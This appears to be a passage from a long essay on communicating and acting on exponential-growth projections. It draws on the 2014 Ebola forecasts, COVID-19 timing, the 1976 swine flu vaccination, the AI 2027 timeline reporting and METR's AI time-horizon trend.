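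They also show how to check whether a model suits an outbreak. They fitted a standard epidemic model with random variation to weekly reports published by 1 October 2014, then simulated outbreaks from it. The simulated counts for Liberia and Guinea fluctuated much more from week to week than the real ones, which suggested that the model was wrong for those countries. The model passed this test for Sierra Leone, though it did less well on a stricter one. CDC used a different model, so it may be a coincidence that its projection also failed in Liberia. Still, a similar check might have alerted CDC to a problem with its model for Liberia, which contributed nearly all the projected cases. CDC still could not have learned from better statistics that growth was about to stop.

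### AI 2027 and its title

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it, with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. The title gives a single year, although the group considered the timing highly uncertain. In January 2026, the group wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, would arrive in 2027.

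Eli Lifland, another author, explained the choice of year in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Lifland acknowledged that vaguer stories are more likely to come true, but he thought a specific one was still valuable because it works through events in detail and gives people concrete hypotheses.

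That is a good defence of a scenario, but readers can easily mistake the most likely year for a likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and a 45% chance of arriving later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and a title naming 2027 has an 82% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland's actual distributions were very wide. In later forecasts, each put more than a century between the 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence.

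Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, and several newspapers covered the change. *The Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The project objected that some articles implied its authors had been confident about 2027. Some articles also compared the year given as most likely in 2025 with a median from the new forecasts, or attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

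Comparing medians for AGI with medians gives a smaller change.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Measuring from the 2027 in the title overstates Kokotajlo's revision by a year. The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates back, but wrong about how far the dates had moved and how confident the authors had been originally. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, admitting that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

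Rewriting a nearly finished scenario whenever its lead author changes his median would be a lot of work, and a 20% chance of something enormous happening soon may well deserve a warning. But if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people may dismiss the whole warning. A title without a year would have avoided that risk and left the story unchanged, though it might have attracted less attention.

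*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's newer forecasts, states that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a newspaper prints a date without that assumption, and companies or governments deliberately slow development, readers may wrongly conclude that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

### The case for alarming numbers, and the case against

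Meltzer told AP "I am not sorry" after the Ebola projection failed. He described more complicated models as out of touch with political needs, and told a story about President Lyndon Johnson rejecting an economist's range by saying "Ranges are for cattle." Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official and former colleague of Meltzer's, thought the high figures had spurred countries to do more. Meltzer gave Scientific American a similar reason, saying that policymakers needed to know that millions of infections were possible.

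The projection may have saved many lives if it brought aid sooner, but the evidence that it did is thin. President Obama had announced the American plan a week before CDC published the paper. CDC had built the model several weeks earlier, and Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that it was one of the reasons officials recommended more aid. That supports giving early projections to decision-makers, but it doesn't show that publicizing the figure of 1.4 million achieved anything more. Other countries made commitments around the same time, but the American announcement may have prompted them.

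Aaron King, the first author of the study of modelling errors, told AP that people lose confidence in public health when its dire predictions don't come true. Peter Doshi of the University of Maryland pointed out that officials know their statistics help justify larger budgets. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health, thought calling an estimate motivational was another way of saying it wasn't scientific. Neither these critics nor Fukuda gave AP any measurements of trust or donations, so the article doesn't show whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

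Even honest forecasters can lose trust, because most warnings about unlikely disasters don't come true. If someone issues ten independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will. If they stated the 10% each time, readers can see that this record isn't very surprising. Without the percentages, it looks like ten false alarms. CDC gave no probability for its projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases, so it couldn't point to one afterwards.

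Johnson's dislike of ranges is also a poor guide to public communication. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, numerical ranges had little effect on readers' trust. A president who insists on one number can have a central estimate, which is different from a worst-case projection.

Numbers chosen for their effect can also mislead the people planning the response. A planner who took the CDC projection literally would have put almost every treatment bed in Liberia, but by late December Sierra Leone had reported more cases than Liberia. In November, the Pentagon cut the number of treatment centres it planned to build in Liberia from 17 to 10, according to Global News' *CDC chief drops worst-case Ebola estimate*.

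Ord's argument supports publishing incomplete evidence, but not selecting the most frightening part of it. A forecaster should usually publish early if people could do something useful before better data arrive, but should give the same number, with the same emphasis, as they would to someone they weren't trying to persuade. CDC had a strong case for urgency, because Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks and beds took months to provide. But it probably wouldn't have emphasized 1.4 million to someone it wasn't trying to persuade, since its own director expected a much lower number.

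### Keeping the conditions attached

Newspapers will put some number in a headline, so the forecaster should choose which one before publishing. A short projection is usually the best choice, because the conditions it assumes have less time to change. If the CDC had followed its own suggested three-month limit, its largest figure would have been roughly 60,000 to 75,000 reported cases in late November. That would still have been far too high, but alarming enough to justify more beds.

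Forecasters should publish what they expect to happen alongside the projection, preferably as a probability. Results for different scenarios should use the same unit and date, so that a journalist can print them together. The headline figure should count what the official statistics count, because readers will compare the two. It should therefore leave out estimates of unreported cases, even though these are important for planning.

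Every projection also needs a date by which it will be replaced. From September 2014, CDC's modellers gave the agency's leaders weekly estimates of the number of active cases. In November, Frieden told the Senate that the old projections wouldn't come to pass, but he didn't provide new ones. The public didn't get an updated projection until 8 January 2015, more than three months after the original paper.

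The update was much better. It looked only 12 weeks ahead, gave each country's figures separately and included upper and lower bounds. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) identified the baseline as the agency's best estimate. The three countries' baselines added up to about 29,600 reported cases by 20 March. The whole epidemic ended with 28,610, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*.

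If a scenario has a date in its title, its first page can give the median and a wide interval, and a public table can list earlier values. The AI Futures Project's history of its medians since 2018 makes it easy to compare medians with medians. It would have helped reporters more if it had been published with the original scenario.

An agency that is also asking for money has a further conflict of interest. Lone Simonsen, a researcher formerly at CDC, suggested to AP that an outside body could do the modelling and report to the agency. Meltzer was wary of relying on outsiders, especially during emergencies. As a compromise, CDC could produce the first estimate and outside modellers could review it soon after publication.

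With these changes, CDC's announcement in September 2014 might have read:

> If reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone keep doubling every 20 days, they will reach about 25,000 by 2 November. We expect fewer, because more treatment beds are opening. If hospitals and communities can isolate 70% of patients by late December, the epidemic should be almost over by 20 January. We will replace this estimate on 7 October.

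## Deciding when to take precautions

Readers of even a well-worded projection still have to decide what to do, and two short calculations can help. The first gives the latest time a precaution can start and still work. The second compares the precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent.

### The latest time to start

The lead time, L, is the delay between deciding on a precaution and its taking effect. If a quantity N doubles every D days, it will have grown to N·2^(L/D) by the time the precaution works. To stay at or below a threshold K, one must therefore start while

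N ≤ K / 2^(L/D).

Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 10,000 patients at once. The table shows the most patients the region can have when it starts a measure and still stay within that capacity, assuming the measure stops growth completely once it takes effect.

| Doubling time | Lead time of 9 days | Lead time of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,250 | 10 |
| 6 days | 3,500 | 310 |
| 20 days | 7,300 | 3,500 |

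With fast growth and a month's lead time, the region has to act when it has ten patients, which few people would call an emergency. Overestimating the doubling time can also make planners act too late. A planner who assumed six days, the upper end of SAGE's estimate in early March 2020, could wait until there were 3,500 patients before starting a measure with a nine-day lead time. If the true doubling time was three days, there would be 28,000 patients by the time the measure took effect.

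A restriction can prevent infections immediately, but people who caught the virus earlier keep arriving at hospital. On 13 March 2020, the British government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves. According to Pellis and colleagues, confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for nine more days. Daily cases rose about eightfold in that time. Italy's cases followed a similar pattern after the government closed schools on 5 March.

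The delays add up when a government introduces one measure at a time and waits to see whether it works. If the first measure does nothing, nine days pass before anyone can tell, and another nine before a second measure shows an effect. At a three-day doubling time, cases grow 64-fold in those 18 days. On 23 March, Britain could not yet tell whether closing pubs and restaurants three days earlier had worked. Pellis and colleagues told SAGE's modelling group that hospitals would probably exceed their planned limits even if the government acted immediately, so the government had to decide on a lockdown without waiting to find out.

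The same formula gives the number of days left before the latest starting date:

D × log₂(K/N) − L.

Doubling the threshold adds one doubling time before it is reached. Pellis and colleagues point out that even the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would have gained only three days. Shortening the lead time by three days, for instance by preparing the legal orders in advance, gains as much time.

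An uncertain doubling time makes the starting date uncertain too. On 27 January 2020, there were 4,515 confirmed cases, and a cautious writer could have put the doubling time anywhere between 1.7 and 7 days. Across that range, a measure with a nine-day lead time, meant to keep the count below 100,000, was either already more than a day late or could have waited another three weeks. Using the shorter doubling time is safer for controlling the epidemic, but it may mean paying for an expensive measure weeks too early, and the timing rule doesn't determine whether that is worthwhile.

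### What a week or a month of delay costs

If a response comes w days late and growth continues in the meantime, all later case numbers are 2^(w/D) times larger, where D is the doubling time in days. Meltzer and colleagues report that in CDC's Ebola scenarios, each month of delay led to about 3.1 times more cases. A doubling time of about 18 days gives the same factor, so the figure follows from the growth rate in CDC's projection and isn't separate evidence about delay. The figure applied only while that growth lasted, which in Liberia was until mid-September 2014.

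*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimated the effect of delay by simulating an earlier response. It first estimated how quickly the virus spread in each US county between 15 March and 3 May 2020, using reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements. It then simulated the same changes in the rate of spread happening one or two weeks earlier. Its first estimate, before peer review, was that acting a week earlier would have avoided 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May, with an interval of 44% to 64%.

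That interval assumes the response would have worked just as well a week earlier. But people stayed home partly because they saw others dying, and a week earlier they had seen fewer deaths. Another objection, from reviewers at Johns Hopkins, is that the study treats all the measures as a single package. It therefore can't show which of them a government should have brought forward.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, described the response as "too little, too late". She concluded that the government should have imposed the lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier, and that modelling showed this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That estimate, which came from the same kind of simulation, has been heavily disputed. She also found that earlier advisory restrictions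 might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

The Inquiry's executive summary went further and said that modelling had "established" a 48% reduction in deaths. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that this word overstated how certain the result was. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, whose evidence supplied the figure, that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 deaths were therefore not the effect of the lockdown's timing alone. Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted for the Inquiry that the wording was too definitive, but maintained that the Inquiry had based its conclusion about timing on all the evidence it heard, not on one model.

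Other critics reject the 48% figure altogether. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average, and calls it "simply not credible" that an extra week could have prevented nearly half of them. Humpherson's correction resolves part of this conflict, because the 48% includes the effect of voluntary measures, which an average effect of lockdowns leaves out. The remaining disagreement is about how much people would have changed their behaviour without orders.

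Simple arithmetic shows that 48% is not an extravagant figure for the whole package. Moving everything w days earlier avoids a share of cases equal to

1 − 2^(−w/D).

If cases double every three days, acting one week earlier gives an 80% reduction. A 48% reduction corresponds to doubling every 7.4 days, much slower than British cases were growing in March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, another simulation for England, estimated that starting both voluntary and compulsory measures a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and 34,000 fewer deaths. Full lockdown would have lasted 35 days instead of 69, because cases would have had less far to fall. If that is right, an earlier response would have been cheaper as well as more effective.

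Comparisons of real places give weaker results than the simulations. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that, across regions, the timing of an order changed the date of the peak by only about a day, although the regions that acted latest took noticeably longer to peak. The date of the peak is a poor measure of how many people died, and regions with worse outbreaks may have acted sooner. Still, the study is a reason to treat the simulated percentages as rough. The evidence supports starting measures early if they work during fast growth, but it doesn't show which ones do or whether their benefits outweigh their harms.

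### Whether a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss X. A precaution costs C and would avert an amount B of that loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pX. With it, the total is C + p(X − B). The second is smaller when

p × B > C.

The precaution is therefore worth taking if p is greater than C/B, the break-even probability. This rule treats all losses as money and assumes that a $2,000 loss is twice as bad as a $1,000 loss. If a large loss would ruin a household, it should take the precaution even when p is somewhat below C/B.

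The advice in *Rationalist prepper thread* to store a month of food is a good test case. The figures here are illustrative. The food costs $300, but the household will eventually eat most of it, so the real cost is about $40 for spoilage, storage and the extra trip. If an epidemic makes shopping dangerous or causes food shortages, having supplies at home is worth $2,000. The table compares this with cancelling all travel for six months, which costs $4,000 in lost fares, work and family visits and averts a $10,000 loss if a severe epidemic arrives.

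| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted | Break-even probability | Expected gain at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of food, later eaten | $40 | $2,000 | 2% | $60 |
| Month of food, later thrown away | $300 | $2,000 | 15% | −$200 |
| Cancelling all travel | $4,000 | $10,000 | 40% | −$3,500 |

The household doesn't need a precise forecast to decide about the food. Any probability above 2% justifies buying it if the family will eat what it stores. If it bought food that nobody likes, the break-even probability would be more than seven times higher.

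The LessWrong post supported this advice with a projection that everyone on Earth would be ill in March. Somebody who gave that a one-in-a-thousand chance could still reasonably buy the food, because it would also help in much milder and more likely epidemics. The p in the rule is the total probability of the situations in which the precaution helps, not the probability that the projection is right. By late March 2020, governments in many countries had ordered people to stay at home, and some goods were scarce, although food production did not collapse. That outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good. On these numbers, it was good in January because a 5% chance was already enough.

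The benefit also depends on what a household already has. One commenter in the thread kept a week of comfortable supplies, enough for about three weeks with rationing, and saw no need for more. For that household, an extra month of supplies might avert a loss of only a few hundred dollars. Precautions also affect other people. The author wanted readers to take only precautions that would still be good if everyone took them. A commenter rejected that rule and preferred to predict what other people would do. Buying food in January satisfied both approaches, because the shops were full and could restock. The same purchase during a rush in March would have left less for people who hadn't prepared.

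Cancelling travel is different because most of what you give up is lost for good. When somebody in the thread asked about a trip to Japan with a stop in Taiwan, the author recommended gloves, goggles and two layers of masks, then added, "in fact, I would not go". Skipping one holiday can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely, especially if the airline gives refunds, but cancelling every trip for six months requires much better evidence.

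Low-probability scenarios can contribute most of the expected loss, which is why the median is a poor basis for these decisions. The reader who estimated a personal risk of six in a million had assumed 3 million infections worldwide. Suppose there was also a 1% chance that half the world would catch the virus. With the reader's own fatality rate and adjustments for age and frequent colds, that scenario alone adds a risk of 20 in a million, more than three times the original total. (The reader's adjustment for city life doesn't fit here, since it would raise the chance of infection above 100%.)

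### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

People who argue for small precautions against large harms tend to remember disasters that happened. But in 1976, the United States vaccinated tens of millions of people against an influenza pandemic that never occurred. That February, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed it had spread among more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities, and *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths.

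Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain why the decision seemed so urgent. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they couldn't resume production for several months. On 13 March, the CDC, which Sencer directed, gave the health secretary four options, ranging from leaving the matter to the market to vaccinating the whole population. It recommended vaccinating everybody, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford accepted the recommendation, and Congress approved the money.

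The programme cost about $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Cases seemed more common than usual, and there was still no swine flu. Federal officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December. Time magazine reported nearly 400 cases linked to the vaccine. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway, so the vaccine caused at most about one case per 110,000 people vaccinated.

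This harm doesn't show that the decision was wrong when the government made it. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 300 people per million and the vaccine would have saved 200 of them. The vaccine caused at most 9 cases of paralysis per million. Counting each case as a death, which overstates the harm, the break-even probability of a pandemic is 9/200, or 4.5%. Sencer and Millar similarly argue, without numbers, that the benefit would have eclipsed the risk if the virus had been spreading.

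However, the memo's comparison of wasted money with deaths left out harm from the vaccine, although nobody could have known the size of that risk in March. It also left out damage to public trust. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a report for the next health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) described a progressive loss of credibility for the health authorities. Part of this loss came from events unrelated to the vaccine's safety. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which Sencer and Millar think convinced the public that something was wrong with it. Three elderly people then died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press covered the deaths intensely even though investigators found no causal link.

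Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism, in the *Reflections* chapter of their report, is that Sencer combined two decisions with very different deadlines. The government had to decide within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to use it. It could have stored the vaccine and started vaccinating only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. One member of the advisory committee had wanted to stockpile it.

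Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. They explain that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Neustadt and Fineberg report that leading sceptics in the states believed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Whether that would have been quick enough depends on the doubling time. Starting from 200 infections, a virus that doubles every week reaches about 76,000 in 60 days, leaving almost the whole country uninfected. One that doubles every three days infects most of the country in the same time. In 1976, the virus wasn't spreading outside Fort Dix, so nobody could measure its doubling time in the general population.

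The lack of stated probabilities also made the programme hard to stop. Officials told Ford that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was unknown. By July there had been no further outbreak, but a pandemic was still possible, so he had no obvious reason to change course. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for separate probabilities of spread and severity, because two people who give different numbers have to explain their reasons. Because many doctors considered such numbers unprofessional, they suggest asking those doctors in advance what evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be.

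They also wanted officials to write down every assumption behind a programme, including the practical ones. The 1976 plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough, but the first trials showed that children needed more. It also assumed that ordinary contracts would settle liability. A senior health official told them that a day spent brainstorming what could go wrong would have caught many of these problems. Such an exercise takes little effort, though it probably wouldn't have predicted Guillain-Barré syndrome.

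Sencer and Millar still conclude that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They were defending their own programme, and Sencer lost his job soon after it ended, but their argument has some merit. A government that never raises a false alarm is almost certainly waiting too long. If a precaution has a break-even probability of 5% and officials take it at exactly that point, it will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The events of 1976 show that officials can often keep most of the protection while making a false alarm less harmful.

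### The value of waiting

A precaution can pass the expected-cost test and still be worth postponing, if better information will arrive soon. Suppose that waiting would show whether the threat is real, but would reduce the loss that the precaution averts from B to B′. Acting now is worth pB − C. Waiting and acting only if the threat is real is worth p(B′ − C). Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × C > p × (B − B′).

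The left side is the expected saving from not taking precautions against a false alarm, and the right side is the expected loss from acting late in a real emergency.

In the travel example, suppose the chance of a severe epidemic is 50%. Cancelling everything now has an expected gain of $1,000, so under the simple rule the traveller should cancel. But if the traveller can find out whether the epidemic will be severe by waiting two weeks, and waiting reduces the loss averted only from $10,000 to $9,000, the expected gain from waiting is $2,500, so waiting is better. The family, however, should buy food now if the shelves will be half empty by the time the threat is clear and the loss averted will fall from $2,000 to $500. At a 5% probability, waiting saves $38 on average but loses $75.

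This extra benefit from keeping a choice open is called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed it for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. A developer can build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. They showed that when a developer expects to learn something by waiting, even one who doesn't mind risk shouldn't build just because the expected benefit slightly exceeds the cost. Waiting has no option value if nothing learned in the meantime could change the decision.

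The damage that a late precaution fails to prevent increases with every doubling. But growth also makes information arrive faster, so even a short wait can be informative, as another week of case counts would have been in January 2020. Waiting is easiest to justify when the delay is short and ends with a definite observation. If no date is set, waiting to know more can continue until the threshold has passed.

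### Precaution and irreversible harm

People use Arrow and Fisher's argument to support both acting and waiting. It can support either, depending on whether the harm or the precaution is irreversible. Once an epidemic grows too large for contact tracing to contain, no later measure restores that possibility, so irreversibility favours acting early. Nobody can undo an injection or give children back a lost school year, so irreversibility favours waiting before vaccinating people or closing schools. In the formula, an irreversible harm increases B − B′, and an irreversible precaution increases C, the loss that people can't recover after a false alarm.

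The 1976 swine flu programme involved two decisions, whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it to people. There was a strong case for making it immediately, because if the roosters needed to fertilise eggs for the vaccine had gone to slaughter, the country would have lost several months of production. A false alarm at that stage would have cost only money. Vaccination, however, exposed millions of people to the risk of a side effect that no later decision could reverse. Separating the two decisions would have let the government make the vaccine early and wait to give it.

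The precautionary principle is an attempt to state the case for early action as a general rule. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the expected-cost rule, which doesn't require certainty either. But it gives little help in choosing among measures, because it doesn't specify which ones are cost-effective.

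Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to prevent a possible harm until somebody proves that there is no danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every option, because both taking precautions and doing nothing create risks, and that it seems to give an answer only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. Neustadt and Fineberg describe an example from the 1976 decision on swine flu vaccination. An adviser considered four cases, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme, and saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme. In the event, there was a programme but no pandemic, and the programme caused harm.

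Defenders of strong precaution can reply that a catastrophe that ends any chance of recovery is much worse than even a serious side effect. Sunstein accepts a version of this and supports extra precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harms, provided that people also consider the harm the precautions might cause. The decision is difficult when both harms are severe, as in a long lockdown during a deadly epidemic. No general principle settles such cases, so someone has to estimate the probabilities and compare the losses, even if only roughly.

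### Ordering precautions by cost

Most of this reasoning supports taking inexpensive, reversible steps first, because they are worth taking even when harm is unlikely, and waiting for evidence could cause greater losses than taking them. For a household, that means buying food it will eat anyway and making refundable bookings. For a government, it means reserving equipment, drafting legal orders and training staff. Many of these steps also shorten the time needed to introduce later measures, so the government can wait longer before deciding on anything drastic.

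The next priority is better measurement. In the example with 10,000 hospital places, a planner who knows only that the doubling time is between three and six days should start a measure with a nine-day lead time at 1,250 patients. If new data show that the doubling time is six days, the planner can wait until there are 3,500 patients, which takes another nine days. A government could use that time to prepare or to find out that the epidemic is slowing. A survey that costs a few million would easily pay for itself if it prevented nine unnecessary days of closed schools and businesses.

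Costly and irreversible steps should start on a trigger, an observation the government has fixed in advance. The timing rule gives the latest safe value for the trigger, with some margin for old or noisy data. If the trigger is a hospital count that is three days old, the planner should add three days to the lead time. The trigger might use an average over several days so that a single bad day doesn't set off a lockdown. But each extra day of averaging uses up time, and if the number of patients doubles every three days, three more days halve the number at which the government can safely start. When the government announces the trigger, it should also say what happens if the trigger is never reached, such as how long it will keep a stockpile before deciding again.

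Every precaution with serious downsides also needs an end date, so that the burden of justification falls on those who want to continue it rather than those who want to stop. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, none of the UK's four governments had an exit strategy when they entered the first lockdown, and they had paid too little attention to its effects on children and vulnerable people. Sencer and Millar found that a programme is especially hard to stop when a president has personally launched it.

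A measure's end date must leave time for its effect to appear. With a nine-day delay, a three-week measure leaves twelve days to see whether growth has slowed. The same delay applies after a government lifts the measure. Pellis and colleagues warn that new infections can then build up unnoticed for several days while detected cases are still falling. A government should therefore set the trigger for reinstating a measure before lifting it.

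## Acting on projections of AI capability

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared the public debate about AI with the first weeks of COVID-19. In a blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he recalled that politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth curves had made it obvious. He thought people were repeating the mistake when they saw AI systems make programming errors and concluded that the systems would never program as well as people or would have little effect. He based his argument on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations.

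If the comparison is sound, planners can treat a rising time horizon much like a rising number of hospital patients and prepare well before it reaches a dangerous level.

### How far the COVID-19 comparison holds

The same arithmetic applies to COVID-19 and AI. If cases double every three days, a measure that takes nine days to work has to start three doublings early. If AI capability doubles every four months, a safeguard that takes a year to build also has to start three doublings early. In both cases, people have to act at an eighth of the level they want to avoid, when the danger still looks small. Schrittwieser is also right that present failures are weak evidence about the near future. An AI system with a time horizon of one hour fails at nearly all week-long tasks, but is only a little over five doublings away from completing half of them.

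COVID-19 is a favourable example, though, because the alarm was justified. The same kind of extrapolation overestimated Ebola cases about thirtyfold, and extrapolating the COVID-19 case counts of January 2020 gave more than a billion cases by late February. Past epidemics are a good reason to prepare for what a curve implies, but not a good reason to trust the final number it projects.

The comparison between AI progress and epidemics is weakest on the cause of the growth. Contagion explains both why an epidemic grows exponentially and what will eventually stop it, and AI research has no known equivalent. Time horizons have grown because companies spent more on computing power and researchers found better methods, and neither process requires a constant doubling time. The nearest equivalent would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems,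 but nobody knows how strong that feedback will be. In a note for METR, a main contributor to its 2025 paper points out that the projected arrival of an automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's model can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes.

Growth that depends on investment also responds differently to projections. When people fear an epidemic, they stay at home, so an alarming projection can help prevent what it describes. An exciting projection of AI progress attracts money and talent, which may speed progress up. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a computer chip. It began as an observation and became an industry plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But investors and governments can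 slow AI development by spending less, whereas an epidemic continues unless people change how they live.

A COVID-19 case is a person with an infection, but the value of a time horizon depends on METR's choice of tasks and scoring rules. The timing rule also needs a threshold. Hospitals have a known number of beds, but no agreed number of hours marks the point where an AI system becomes dangerous. Task length doesn't determine danger, since a system that can finish a month of ordinary programming may be harmless and one that can break into a bank in an afternoon is not.

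### What a capability trend says about the world

People who accept METR's trend still disagree about what it implies outside METR's tests. The note for METR warns against several popular conclusions, including the idea that a ten-hour horizon lets a company hand over every task shorter than ten hours. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at such levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite contains.

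Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI systems take over. A better system may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated. If each failure takes a person twice as long to fix, that person spends as much time on fixes as before. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, one would have to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves.

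Horizon length also depends on the type of work. A follow-up to the 2025 paper found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both kinds of ability double every four months, screen work is about two years behind software, and if they double every seven months, three to four years. An objection about the growth rate in other fields is therefore more serious than one about the level of performance, which may only postpone the date.

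Marcus objects in *The latest AI scaling graph* that progress in programming need not carry over to other kinds of thinking, because developers can generate extra training data for programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR partly agrees in its note. Companies can train their systems on any task that a computer can score, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overstate performance on real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the people who supplied the human times as a small, biased sample. The complaint about the sample matters less for a projection, because a constant error in the human times leaves the slope unchanged.

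METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The problem grows as tasks get longer, because work that takes months usually involves other people. At the time of METR's note, none of its tasks had an AI system consult a person along the way. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that a system can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. According to the note, there is no right answer about which meaning to use.

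The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even a perfect measure of AI capability would be little help in predicting its effects. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain: researchers develop a capability, companies build products around it, users learn how to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks have long been apparent. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a limit that also applies to development. The makers of a self-driving car have to test it in real traffic to learn from its failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

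Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they advise readers not to change their minds because one new model disappoints or impresses. They mention that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about the technology but wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged.

Their view has two exceptions. The first is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless one occurs, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. The second is misuse. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that a hospital may need years to adopt an AI system but a criminal doesn't. The danger from misuse depends on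 whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability, so slow adoption by ordinary organisations offers no protection and may leave them exposed.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that extrapolating from AI's present abilities understates future change. He accepts that this method works well for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but argues that it fails for tasks they can't do at all, which he expects to produce most of the economic gains. As evidence, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which were AI's most prominent abilities nine years later.

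Erdil's main target is a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could help with 20% of tasks, and using them would be worth the cost in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 30% of the labour cost on them, and labour is half the total cost, so each becomes 15% cheaper. That is a productivity gain of about 17.6%, and

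0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%.

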